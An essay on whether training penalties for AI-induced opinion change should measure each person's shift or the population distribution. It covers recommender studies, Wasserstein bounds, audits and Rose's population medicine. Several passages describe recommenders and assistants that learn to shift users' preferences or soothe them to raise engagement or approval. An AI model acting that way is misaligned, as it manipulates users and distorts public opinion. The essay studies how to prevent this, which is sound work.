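# Penalizing Shifts in Public Opinion versus Change in Individual People

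## What a penalty on changing people's opinions is

Many people now get the material from which they form opinions through recommenders and assistants. A recommender, such as a social media feed, chooses and orders the content a person sees. An assistant answers in conversation and is usually a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Both can change what their users think, even if nobody intended it. A penalty on changing opinions is a term that designers add to a system's training objective to reduce its reward when it causes such changes. Designers can compute the penalty from changes in each person's opinions or from changes in the spread of opinion across the whole population. One method can penalize a system that the other does not, and researchers disagree about which to use, or whether to use either.

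For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a feature that used a language model to improve users' posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) describe a user who drafts a mild sentence about AI as a possible teaching aid and clicks a button to improve it. The model returns a rousing call to embrace AI in education, which the user finds more engaging and posts. To test whether such rewrites favor one side in practice, the researchers gave nine language models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning, and scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) before and after. The models shifted the texts on most topics, and models from different companies shifted them in largely similar directions, such as toward gun control and away from atheism. LinkedIn has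 since dropped the feature, but while it ran, a bias in one model could shift the posts of many people, each of whom had approved a small edit.

Other work has measured people's opinions rather than texts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports a 2023 field experiment in which Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made their political opinions more conservative. One of the researchers told PsyPost (2026) that the effects ranged from about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. That is small by the usual conventions, and probably too small for a participant's friends to notice, though seven weeks is also short compared with the years people spend on such feeds.

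### Why training on engagement or approval moves opinion

Developers commonly train recommenders to raise engagement (clicks, viewing time) and assistants to win users' approval. The problem is that neither objective accounts for effects on people's opinions. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender whose score depends on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

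Whether a recommender learns to change its users' interests depends on how developers train it. Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news service whose users' interests drift with what they read. They then added an outer training loop that runs several copies of the recommender in parallel and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. With this loop, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further. The loop compares copies on their results over a longer period, so it can favor those whose earlier choices changed what users were interested in. The simulation had drift built in, but changing the training method increased it even though the objective stayed the same.

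The same logic applies to any system that gets its reward from people whose views it can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to love them after enough exposure. The system earns −100 for showing him the first one, because he still objects, and +100 for each one after his views have changed. Over any run of more than two steps, the system earns the most total reward by converting him. In a milder example, Alice asks an assistant for help eating well. The assistant is trained on her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her does.

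None of this requires a designer with a political aim. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds that a person's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies, so the system may have partly created what looks like a standing preference.

### The penalty formula

AI safety researchers worked out the general remedy on simulated robots. An agent that has to cross a room quickly will walk through a vase, because nothing in its reward mentions vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed to subtract a charge for disturbing the world, whatever the disturbance happens to be:

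total reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) separates three design decisions in this formula. The baseline is the state with which the designer compares the present one. The deviation measure d turns the difference into a number. The weight λ sets how much task reward the system will give up to avoid one unit of deviation. For opinions, the baseline is the opinions people would hold without the system, and the induced shift is the difference between those and the opinions they hold with it. At λ = 0 the system ignores its effect on opinion. At a very large λ the best policy is to say nothing that could change anyone's mind.

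The penalty's weight should be neither too small nor too large, because some change is intended. Alongside the vase example, Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The penalty should be small enough that the reward for the omelette outweighs it. Similarly, someone who asks an assistant whether a vaccine is safe wants a better-founded opinion than they had before.

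The choice of baseline can give the system bad incentives. If the baseline is the opinions people held on the day the system launched, the system loses reward whenever people change their minds, for whatever reason, so it has a motive to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the equivalent with a robot in a sushi restaurant, which took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it and altering the starting state. Comparing with what would have happened if the system had done nothing removes that motive but creates another. A robot that earns its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. An assistant under the same rule might answer the vaccine question well, collect its reward, and then have reason to talk the user back into the old view.

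*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a feed of randomly chosen items to approximate what would happen if the recommender did nothing, and trains penalized recommenders on simulated users. Krueger and colleagues would rather remove the incentive to change people than reward a system for keeping them as they are, because good arguments and new evidence also change people. But Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out that even short-sighted recommenders, which lack this incentive, can shift users' preferences in systematic and unwelcome ways.

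### One person's path and the spread across people

The formula doesn't specify what "state" means when the world consists of people with opinions. It could mean each person's path, which is their opinions over time, or the distribution, which is how many people hold each position at a given moment. A per-user penalty uses paths and averages each person's distance from their own baseline, often ignoring any distance below some tolerance. A population penalty compares two distributions, so it doesn't depend on who holds which view.

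*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) shows how much individual opinions can change even when the distribution of opinions in the population does not. In its model, a user's next opinion is a weighted mix of their original leaning, their current opinion and the item the recommender shows them. If the recommender draws one random item for each user and repeats it forever, each user's opinion settles at a blend of their original leaning and that item. Suppose the items follow the same bell curve as the users' original opinions, with standard deviation σ, and the original leaning has no lasting weight. Each user's opinion then ends up matching their item. The population has the same bell curve as before, so the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions (the least average movement needed to turn one into the other) is zero.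 But the average squared change per person is 2σ², a typical move of about 1.4 standard deviations, which is more than ten times the effect in the X experiment.

The model assumes a match between items and opinions for convenience, and it leaves out users' influence on one another. But the gap remains under somewhat looser assumptions. If the original leaning keeps half the weight in the final blend, the same formulas give a typical individual change of 0.71σ and a distance of 0.29σ between the initial and final distributions, the second of which is narrower.

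Ordinary polls would miss the reshuffle because they interview a fresh sample each time. They can measure movement in overall opinion, which survey researchers call net change, but not the movement of individuals, called gross change. *Longitudinal Surveys* (Hillygus and Snell, 2015) gives the example of American campaign polls, which typically find about 5 percent of voters undecided at any given point. Surveys that re-interview the same people show that it isn't always the same 5 percent. Support for a party can hold steady while most of its individual voters come and go (IZA World of Labor, *The need for and use of panel data*).

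Fresh samples can also show a shift in opinion when nobody has changed their mind, because the membership of the population has changed. Hillygus and Snell note that cross-sectional polls alone make it hard to tell how much of Americans' swing on same-sex marriage came from people changing their minds and how much from younger generations replacing older ones. A feed can likewise shift the distribution of opinion among its users by driving moderates away.

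A panel, which re-interviews the same people over time, shows how each person's opinions change, though some participants drop out and repeated questioning may alter the answers. Even a panel can't measure a person's induced shift, because nobody can observe the same person over the same month both with and without the feed. A randomized experiment like the one on X avoids this problem only by comparing groups. Population penalties are therefore easier to apply in practice, because designers can estimate the group difference directly, whereas a per-user penalty needs a model that predicts what each person would otherwise have thought.

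### Ten people on a line

Put ten people on a scale from 0 (firmly against some policy) to 100 (firmly for it), at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. Their mean opinion is 50 and the standard deviation is 28.7. Suppose the designer sets a tolerance of 5 points, so that the per-user penalty charges only for the part of a move beyond 5. Four things might happen after an AI system arrives:

- The person at 25 and the person at 75 swap views, and nobody else moves.
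- Everyone drifts 3 points toward "for".
- Everyone moves a tenth of the way toward 50, so the range narrows from 5–95 to 9.5–90.5.
- The five people below 50 move down 4 points and the five above it move up 4, so the gap in the middle widens from 10 points to 18.

| Change | Average move per person | Per-user penalty with tolerance 5 | New mean | New standard deviation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
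| Two people swap | 10 | 9 | 50 | 28.7 | 0 |
| Everyone drifts | 3 | 0 | 53 | 28.7 | 3 |
| The range narrows | 2.5 | 0 | 50 | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| The group splits | 4 | 0 | 50 | 32.3 | 4 |

The per-user penalty with a tolerance detects only the swap, while a population penalty based on the Wasserstein distance detects every case except the swap. A cruder population penalty that tracks only the mean would detect only the drift, so it would not penalize a system that pushed people's opinions apart without moving the mean.

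Without the tolerance, however, the per-user penalty is positive for all four changes. In general, a per-user penalty on plain distance is positive whenever the distribution of opinion changes. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average move that turns the old distribution into the new one, and people's actual moves are one way of doing that, so it can never exceed the average individual move. On a line, the two are equal whenever nobody overtakes anybody, as in the last three rows. So a per-user penalty overlooks small common shifts only because of a tolerance, which may be the unofficial one that arises when a 3-point change in one person is too small to detect. At any tolerance, a per-user penalty can't distinguish one pattern from another. It would be exactly the same for a four-point drift by everyone as for the four-point split.

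### Where the disagreement lies

Some researchers would penalize the shift a system causes in each person's opinions, because individuals are the ones it can manipulate. Others would penalize change in the distribution of opinion across the population, because shifts too small to matter to any one person can add up to a change in public opinion. A different approach leaves opinions out of the objective and limits what the system may show or say. Critics of population penalties object that a company with a target for the distribution of opinion is steering public opinion, however good the target. Some of the open questions are about values, above all which property of public opinion to protect: its average, its variety, or the distance between opposing camps. Others are empirical: how far AI systems move opinion, whether they push it in one direction, whether they narrow the range of views,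 and whether they influence people who never use them. Two more questions arise once nearly everyone uses AI: what happens when a system learns from people it has already influenced, and what could serve as the baseline with so few non-users left.

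## The case for penalizing change in each person

The main argument for a per-user penalty is that manipulation happens to individual people. Suppose a feed moves one voter from left to right by playing on his loneliness, and another from right to left by playing on her fear of crime. Each party's total support stays the same. Advocates of a per-user penalty would say that both voters have been wronged, and that the second wrong doesn't make up for the first.

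A population penalty treats people as interchangeable. That works for counting votes but not for consent, because nobody can agree to be manipulated on someone else's behalf, and only the person who changed can look back and regret it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds this into a theoretical proposal that would let an AI system pursue a person's well-being only within limits on what it does to that person over time. One constraint limits how far the person's preferences depart from where a baseline system would have left them. Another, called reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person would be at the end, looking back on the whole course of events. No population statistic could replace this second constraint. Its weakness is that the system has helped shape the person who looks back. For example, Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries about her health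 until she was content with fast food, would endorse the result.

The average individual move can't be smaller than the Wasserstein distance, so a designer who keeps the average move below 2 points, with no tolerance, also keeps public opinion within 2 points of where it would have been. Limiting the shift in the distribution doesn't limit how much individuals change.

### How much a stable distribution can hide

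In the model that Lanzetti and colleagues use, the size of the gap depends on how much of their original leaning people keep. Each user's opinion x follows the rule

x(k+1) = α·x(0) + β·x(k) + (1 − α − β)·u(k)

where x(0) is the original leaning, x(k) the opinion at step k, and u(k) the item that the recommender shows at that step. The recommender can't observe opinions. It receives only a reward, such as a click, that grows as the item gets closer to the user's opinion. Every so often it tries a random item, and in between it repeats whichever item has earned the most so far.

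Each trial can succeed or fail, so the possible histories multiply too fast for an exact general solution. Lanzetti and colleagues therefore solve two extreme cases. In the first, the recommender repeats one random item to each user forever, and the user's opinion settles at

final opinion = η·x(0) + (1 − η)·u, with η = α/(1 − β)

so η is the share of the original leaning that survives. Take a user who gives a weight of 0.1 to the original leaning, 0.5 to the current opinion and 0.4 to the item. Then η = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the item ends up supplying four fifths of the user's opinion. This happens quickly: the remaining gap halves at every step, so after five steps the user has covered 97 percent of the distance.

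Suppose again that the items follow the same bell curve as the public's original opinions, with standard deviation σ. The final opinions are a sum of two independent bell curves with standard deviations ησ and (1 − η)σ, which is again a bell curve, with standard deviation σ√(η² + (1 − η)²). For two bell curves with the same center, the type-2 Wasserstein distance (which squares each move, averages the squares and takes the root) is simply the difference between their standard deviations:

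W₂ = σ·(1 − √(η² + (1 − η)²))

Each person, meanwhile, moves by (1 − η) times the gap between their item and their original leaning. The gap between two independent draws from the same bell curve has a mean square of 2σ², which gives

mean squared individual change = 2(1 − η)²σ²

At η = 0.2, the distribution moves by about 0.18σ, while the root-mean-square individual change is about 1.13σ, more than six times as much. On a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 20, the distribution moves about 3.5 points and the typical person moves about 23.

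The first formula also gives the same answer when η and 1 − η are swapped, which is awkward for a population penalty. At η = 0.8, users keep four fifths of their original leaning and the typical individual change is only 0.28σ, but the distribution again moves by 0.18σ. A penalty on the Wasserstein distance would therefore be the same for a feed that replaced most of what people thought as for one that changed it slightly.

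The gap between individual and population change depends on how the recommender behaves. In the second extreme case, it shows every user a fresh random item at every step, and the items average out and pull everyone toward the middle. With the same weights as before, the formulas for this case give a distribution half as wide as the original. The distribution has therefore moved by 0.50σ, which a population penalty would easily detect, while the typical individual change is 0.92σ. Real recommenders are probably somewhere between the extremes, and Lanzetti and colleagues simulated this middle ground by varying how often the system tries something new. When users gave little weight to their original leaning, the settings with the largest individual changes had the smallest change in the distribution. The pattern faded as the weight rose to 0.2. Because they scaled each measure by its own maximum,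 the simulations show that the two can move in opposite directions, but not how large the gap is.

### Training a recommender with a per-user penalty

Carroll and colleagues (2022) use a learned model of how preferences change to estimate what each person would have wanted without the system. They represent a person's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and an item as another list, x. The item's value to the person, which they treat as engagement, is the dot product x·u.

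The training data contain only what past recommenders showed and what people chose. A neural network takes a person's history as input and outputs a probability distribution over their current preferences. An assumed rule then converts those preferences into predicted choices, with the odds of choosing an item rising exponentially with its value. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones. Without an assumed choice rule, the researchers could not infer preferences from clicks.

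To test a new recommender before release, a designer can let it pick items for a simulated user, draw a choice from a network's prediction of what the user will choose, add that choice to the user's history and repeat. A second network estimates the person's initial preferences from their later choices. Together, the two networks let the designer estimate how the same person would have developed with a different recommender from the first day.

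The next step is to decide which changes count as acceptable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define manipulation. They list some "safe shifts", meaning changes they trust not to be especially harmful, and penalize departures from them. One candidate is no change at all from the person's initial preferences, which they call very crude. The other is the change that would happen under a random feed. Their ideal would be a person who could take in all the available content and choose freely among it, and the random feed is a practical substitute because it at least removes the recommender's own aims. (The choice between such baselines gets harder once nearly everyone uses AI.) The distance from a safe shift is

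D = Σ E[x·u − x·u_safe]

where the sum runs over time, x is the item the person chose, u is their preferences under the recommender, u_safe is the preferences they would have had under the safe shift, and E is an average over random outcomes. The designers then maximize

engagement − ν₁·D(initial preferences) − ν₂·D(random feed)

Engagement, x·u, also appears inside both distances. After collecting terms and rescaling, the objective becomes a weighted sum of each chosen item's value to the person as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have been under a random feed. Carroll and colleagues gave these three values equal weight, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3.

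The rearranged formula shows that the penalty rewards the system for choosing items the person would have valued anyway, and that a change in preferences counts only if it changes how much the person values the items they chose. In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item is worth the cosine of the angle between the two. Take an item at 100° and a person who would have been at 70° but whom the feed has moved to 130°. The item is 30° away in both cases, so its value is the same and D is zero, although the feed moved the person by 60°. A political example could be a reader who moves from slightly left of a favorite columnist to slightly right of her. A whole population could make that move without adding to the penalty, so the guarantee that small individual changes imply a small change in the distribution doesn't hold for this distance. Carroll and colleagues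 note that designers could use a different distance.

### What the simulation found

The simulated users began with preferences clustered around 130° on the circle. At each step they drifted toward preferences that would make the feed they expected more enjoyable, and they expected future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one. Their choices were less random near 80° and much less random near 270°, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving them to either place. With a random feed, users mostly drifted to 80°, the nearer one. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement drove them to 270°.

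The results below are averages over 1,000 simulated users and use their true preferences instead of estimates. "Short-sighted" recommenders maximize only the immediate reward.

| Recommender | Engagement (value under current preferences) | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
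| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that were worth nothing by their initial preferences. Adding the penalty cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight. It is about 30 percent, which is a lot for a company that depends on advertising, although the result is only 8 percent below what the unpenalized short-sighted recommender achieved. The rise in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the penalized system had learned to maximize that sum. It does show that the system could satisfy both people's original preferences and their new ones, with some sacrifice.

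In practice, designers would have only the learned model of users, so the researchers also trained recommenders entirely inside it and scored them on the true preferences. The penalized system again did far better, with a sum of 15.52 against 3.36. The learned model's estimate was close for the penalized system, at 15.15, but for the unpenalized system it was 7.17, more than double the true sum. The estimate was less accurate for the system that changed people more, perhaps because the model had learned from the histories of milder recommenders. The model still ranked the two systems correctly, which is enough to choose between them but not to set a legal limit on either.

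Carroll and colleagues built the environment so that a long-term recommender would have a reason to manipulate users, and they say that not every real setting will. Their experiment shows that a per-user penalty can restrain a recommender. But the simulated users all started in roughly the same place and the recommender pushed them in the same direction, so a population penalty would have detected the change too. The experiment doesn't include a case like the one in Lanzetti and colleagues' model, where only a per-user penalty would detect anything.

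More recent work still tests simulated users rather than real ones. *SimUSER* (2025) replaces hand-written rules with 50 simulated users played by language models. In one experiment the recommender offered them only action and horror films, and the researchers asked them to rate 500 randomly chosen films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of scrolling. The simulated users came to rate those two genres higher, particularly after 20 pages, and tended to rate very different genres lower. The experiment measured an induced shift but didn't train a recommender to avoid one. The ratings may also reflect the idea, picked up from the models' training text, that people like what they see often. Still, simulated users of this kind are useful for testing a penalty because researchers can run the same user twice from the same starting point, once with the feed and once without it, which is impossible with a person.

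### Comparing what two people see

Regulators could protect individuals without estimating anyone's preferences by checking whether a platform treats similar people alike. Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, propose an audit for "counterfactual regulations", which require a platform's filter to give similar results for two paired inputs. The inputs can be invented users who differ in only one respect. For instance, a regulator might require that advertisements not depend on a user's sexual orientation, or that left-leaning and right-leaning users get similar medical advice about COVID-19.

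"Similar" here means that nobody could reliably work out from a person's later decisions, on any subject, which feed that person had seen. The auditor can check this without knowing any real person's decisions, by considering the hypothetical user whose beliefs follow the feed most closely, whom Cen and Shah call the "most gullible user". If even that user would end up with nearly the same beliefs after either feed, so would everyone else. The auditor runs the filter on both inputs, estimates the beliefs that each feed supports, and flags the pair if the estimates differ by more than chance would explain.

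In the simplest case the two feeds differ only in their average slant, and the auditor knows the spread s of slants within a feed. The test then flags the pair when

(difference in average slant)² / s² ≥ (2/m)·χ²(1 − ε)

where m is the number of items in each feed, ε is the rate of false alarms the auditor accepts, and χ² is a standard statistical threshold. With 50 items and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test flags any difference above 0.39s. The guarantees are exact only for very long feeds. The false-alarm rate also applies to each pair separately, so an auditor who tests 1,000 pairs should expect around 50 false alarms from a platform that complies perfectly. Cen and Shah allow for a rule under which some fraction of the pairs may fail.

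The audit tests pairs because average results can look good even when results for a minority are bad. The same concern for individuals motivates a per-user penalty, but the audit addresses only differences in treatment. A platform that gives everyone the same feed will pass, since the difference in average slant is zero, even if the feed is propaganda that changes every reader's mind in the same direction.

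Cen and Shah do find that the audit encourages variety within feeds. The threshold depends on the spread s, so a platform that widens the range of items can keep a larger difference in average slant between its left-leaning and right-leaning users and still pass. In the simple case above, doubling the spread doubles the difference allowed. In their example, left-leaning and right-leaning users would both get medical advice from outlets on both sides. Under some conditions the platform gives up no revenue, because it can add variety along a dimension that doesn't affect its profits. Whether the added variety helps depends on what people do with it.

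To catch a slanted feed that goes to everyone, the auditor needs a comparison outside the platform's own choices. Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, compare each user's feed with a reference feed, which the platform would have assembled if it had considered only that user's interests. They measure how different the two feeds are for each user and average over users:

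V = (1/N)·Σ distance(user's feed, user's reference feed)

Opposite effects don't cancel in V, because it is an average of distances. If a feed slants left for one person and right for another, both slants raise V. But a large effect on a small group may barely raise the average. If the feed's distance from the reference is 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, for ten users in a thousand and 0 for everyone else, V is only 0.009. Using the maximum over users instead of the average would give 0.9.

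Huleihel and Refael prefer the average anyway, for practical reasons. Anyone can open an account, so an adversary could trigger a violation by creating users more gullible than any real one. A hypothetical most gullible user may also be unrealistically gullible, which would produce constant false alarms. They also object that a worst-case rule leaves no room for ordinary changes of mind, since the platform is in violation as soon as its most impressionable user shifts slightly. This last objection applies to any strict per-user limit. Defenders of individual protection could respond by allowing larger changes, or by setting the limit at a high percentile of users instead of the maximum, but either choice leaves somebody unprotected.

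### Good changes and bad changes

All these measures record how much a person or a feed changed, but not whether the change was manipulation. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematics alone may be unable to settle that question. They show that the influence that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which seems obviously wrong, can be made to look desirable by keeping every number in the example and changing only the story about what the system exposes him to. They also compare eight ways of defining what a system should do when preferences change. Each either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that in many settings the best policy is to do nothing.

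A penalty based on initial preferences can also do harm, because it protects people from being talked out of views they would be better off without. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without it.

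The 2022 paper gives a partial answer by treating the penalty as a precaution. Its safe shifts are those the designers are fairly confident won't lead to anything terrible, and a large departure from them is a reason to investigate. The researchers accept that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the penalty will sometimes fall on systems that changed people harmlessly or for the better.

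## The case for penalizing change in the whole population

Suppose public opinion on a policy follows a bell curve centered on the line between "against" and "for", so a vote would end in a tie. An AI system then moves every person 0.05 standard deviations toward "for". On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, that is one point. Friends would not notice the change, and hardly anyone would find much to regret about it later. Yet the share of people on the "for" side rises from 50 to 52 percent. In an electorate of 100 million, that means two million people have crossed the line, and "for" would now win by four points.

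Everyone who crossed was within a point of the line beforehand, so the system hasn't converted anyone in the usual sense. The drift has a proportionally larger effect on strong views. The share of people more than two standard deviations toward "for" goes from 2.3 to 2.6 percent, an increase of about an eighth. Advocates of a population penalty think designers should prevent results like these even when no individual change would be worth preventing.

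### Sick people and sick populations

Medicine had a version of this argument long before recommenders existed. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) separated two questions that doctors tend to conflate: why one person falls ill while another doesn't, and why a whole population has so much of a disease. He pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing sick people with healthy ones would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only inherited susceptibility would separate the two groups. He also compared the blood pressure of Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Blood pressure varied about as much within each group, probably for much the same reasons, but the whole London distribution was higher. Someone who studied only why one civil servant had higher blood pressure than another could miss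 whatever had raised it for all of them.

Rose also showed why looking for the worst-affected people can miss most of the harm. In the data he used, the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome was 0.7 per 1,000 for mothers under 30 and almost 35 per 1,000 for mothers over 45. But the younger mothers had 78 percent of all births and therefore about half of the cases, while mothers aged 40 and over had 13 percent of the cases. A per-user penalty aimed at people whom a feed has changed drastically can miss most of the harm in the same way.

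A cause can be responsible for nearly all of a problem while explaining little about who has it. *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot's commentary on Rose's paper, reports that age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7 percent of the individual variation in lung cancer deaths among British civil servants, although 95 percent of those deaths were among smokers. The share is even smaller in the opinion example. If half the population used the system and drifted by 0.05 standard deviations, using it would account for about 0.06 percent of the variation in people's opinions. A researcher trying to explain why one neighbor supports the policy and another opposes it would be right to ignore the system, even though it could have decided the vote.

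Rose recommended shifting the whole distribution. From American heart-disease data, he calculated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 millimeters of mercury would prevent about 30 percent of the deaths attributable to blood pressure. But each person gains very little, so few are eager to take part. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes the resulting "individualising pull" of money, evaluation and political attention toward people who are visibly at risk. A company deciding which side effects to measure probably faces the same pull, since the family of a user radicalized by its feed may complain, but a one-point shift in public opinion produces no such complaint.

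*Incitement, genocide, genocidal terror, and the upstream role of indoctrination* applies Rose's model to beliefs and proposes that indoctrinating a whole population moves its average beliefs toward those of the people who commit violence. It allows that a few extreme people may sometimes influence everyone else instead. In medicine, Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, question whether shifting the whole distribution is the best way to prevent adult obesity. If distributions can change shape as well as shift, a population penalty should compare entire distributions, as the Wasserstein distance does, and not only their averages.

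The bigger difference is that lower blood pressure is usually better, whereas people disagree about which way opinion ought to move. Rose argued that removing an abnormal exposure, such as cigarette smoke, deserves some presumption of safety, but that people who want to add a protective measure, such as a drug for everyone, must first show that it is safe. Penalizing the shift that an AI system causes is closer to removing an exposure, while setting a target for what the public should believe is closer to adding the drug.

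### Effects too small to notice

Someone could accept all of Rose's arithmetic and still doubt that a company does wrong by changing each person imperceptibly. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known argument against that doubt. *What We Together Do*, his 1988 draft paper, reviews two cases from his earlier book. In the first, many wounded men lie in the desert, and each of an equal number of helpers can pour a pint of water into a cart that will serve all the men equally. Each pint gives each man one more drop. If trivial benefits don't count, no helper has any reason to pour, which is clearly false. In the second, each of many torturers presses a button that raises every victim's pain by an amount too small to feel. Together they cause agony, and Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that none of them acts wrongly.

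Parfit's book had offered two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. One adds up the tiny effects of each person's act on everyone it touches, and the other appeals to what the torturers do as a group. By 1988 Parfit thought the first was enough. He imagines a torturer's innocent nephew who presses the button once, on a holiday when nobody else is working. The machines are already half primed, and the nephew can't tell whether other torturers or a flash of lightning primed them. The victims suffer the same extra pain in both cases, so Parfit concludes that pressing the button is wrong in both. On this view, a company that slightly shifts the opinions of millions of people can't excuse itself by pointing out that no other company is doing the same.

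Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit that people shouldn't ignore acts with imperceptible effects on large numbers of others. But she called three of his main arguments "highly questionable", including the claim that a pain can become less bad by an amount the sufferer can't notice.

The case against shifting public opinion doesn't depend on that claim. In Parfit's torture case, the tiny effects add up within each victim. In the vote, each person changes only slightly, but the changes add up across people to produce an election result that everyone can see.

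A vote has a threshold, however, and a four-point swing changes nothing if one side was going to win by ten. Parfit himself uses voting as the classic case in which an additional act can have no effect. But designers can't know years in advance which votes will be close, and a widely used system may influence hundreds of them. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that to flip an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania." He and his colleagues had more than 2,500 people write short essays, some with suggestions from a writing assistant the researchers had deliberately biased. People who got the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale. That is a large effect, from a bias stronger than most products are likely to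 have, but the aggregation argument would still apply to a much smaller effect.

### The reply: just add up the individual changes

Defenders of a per-user penalty can accept everything so far and reply that if tiny effects count, we should measure them in each person and add them up. They can argue that this sum would account for any change in the population. This is their best reply, and it rests on the bound from the ten-person example, which has a short proof, that the Wasserstein distance never exceeds the average individual change.

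Call the number of people n. Person i would have held opinion bᵢ without the system and holds xᵢ with it. The average individual change is

A = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − bᵢ|

For the Wasserstein distance, picture each person's baseline opinion as a small heap of sand, weighing 1/n, at position bᵢ. Someone has to move the sand so that it forms heaps of the same weight at x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. A transport plan is a table whose entry γᵢⱼ gives the amount of sand that goes from bᵢ to xⱼ. Each row must add up to 1/n, because every old heap must be cleared, and so must each column, because every new heap must be complete. The cost of a plan is the amount of sand times the distance it travels:

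cost = Σ γᵢⱼ |bᵢ − xⱼ|, summed over all i and j

The Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, is the cost of the cheapest plan. One plan is always available, which is to send each person's sand to the place where that person actually went. In that table, γᵢᵢ = 1/n and every other entry is zero. Its rows and columns add up correctly, and its cost is (1/n) Σ |bᵢ − xᵢ|, which is A. The cheapest plan can't cost more than this one, so

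W₁ ≤ A

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or on why people changed. It also works for squared distances, and Lanzetti and colleagues use that version in their proofs. So a per-user penalty that measures every change perfectly and counts all of it can't be zero when public opinion has shifted.

A per-user penalty always registers a shift in mean opinion, but the shift may add too little to it. Suppose an assistant moves people's opinions in both directions, and the individual changes follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. The average absolute change, which is the per-user penalty, is 0.239. Adding a common drift of 0.05 raises it only to 0.243, because the drift lengthens the moves of people who were already going that way and shortens most of the moves in the other direction. The drift therefore adds about 0.003 to the penalty, roughly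 a fifteenth of the 0.05 it would add if the assistant changed people's opinions in no other way.

A Wasserstein penalty has a related weakness. It measures how far opinion moves, but the effect on a vote also depends on how many people are near the line between voting for and against. If opinions follow a bell curve centered on that line, a drift of 0.05 moves two percent of people across it. If 30 percent of the public were just below the line, the same drift could move all of them across. A designer who cares about close votes would have to measure vote shares directly.

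### How a tolerance or a square hides a shift

The proof covers a penalty proportional to the full size of each change. Designers often choose other penalties, usually for good reasons.

A tolerance leaves room for ordinary changes of mind and for measurement error. But if it is set at 0.1 standard deviations, everyone's opinion can shift by up to 0.1 in the same direction without penalty, and a shift of 0.1 is enough to turn a tied vote into 54 to 46. A system that maximizes its reward, and gains engagement by moving people, has an incentive to move everyone by the full amount allowed.

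Squaring each change before averaging is another common choice. It penalizes large individual changes heavily, which fits the aim of protecting people from manipulation, and it makes the mathematics easier. But it penalizes small changes spread across many people only lightly. Moving everyone by 0.05 gives an average square of 0.0025. Moving 1 percent of people by 0.5 gives the same result (0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025), although the average change is only a tenth as large.

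| Measure | Everyone moves 0.05 SD | A random 1 percent move 0.5 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute change | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Average change beyond a tolerance of 0.1 SD | 0 | 0.004 |
| Average squared change | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Result of a tied vote | 52.0 to 48.0 | 50.2 to 49.8 |

The penalty with a tolerance is zero for the pattern that has ten times the effect on the vote but not for the other pattern, while the squared penalty is the same for both.

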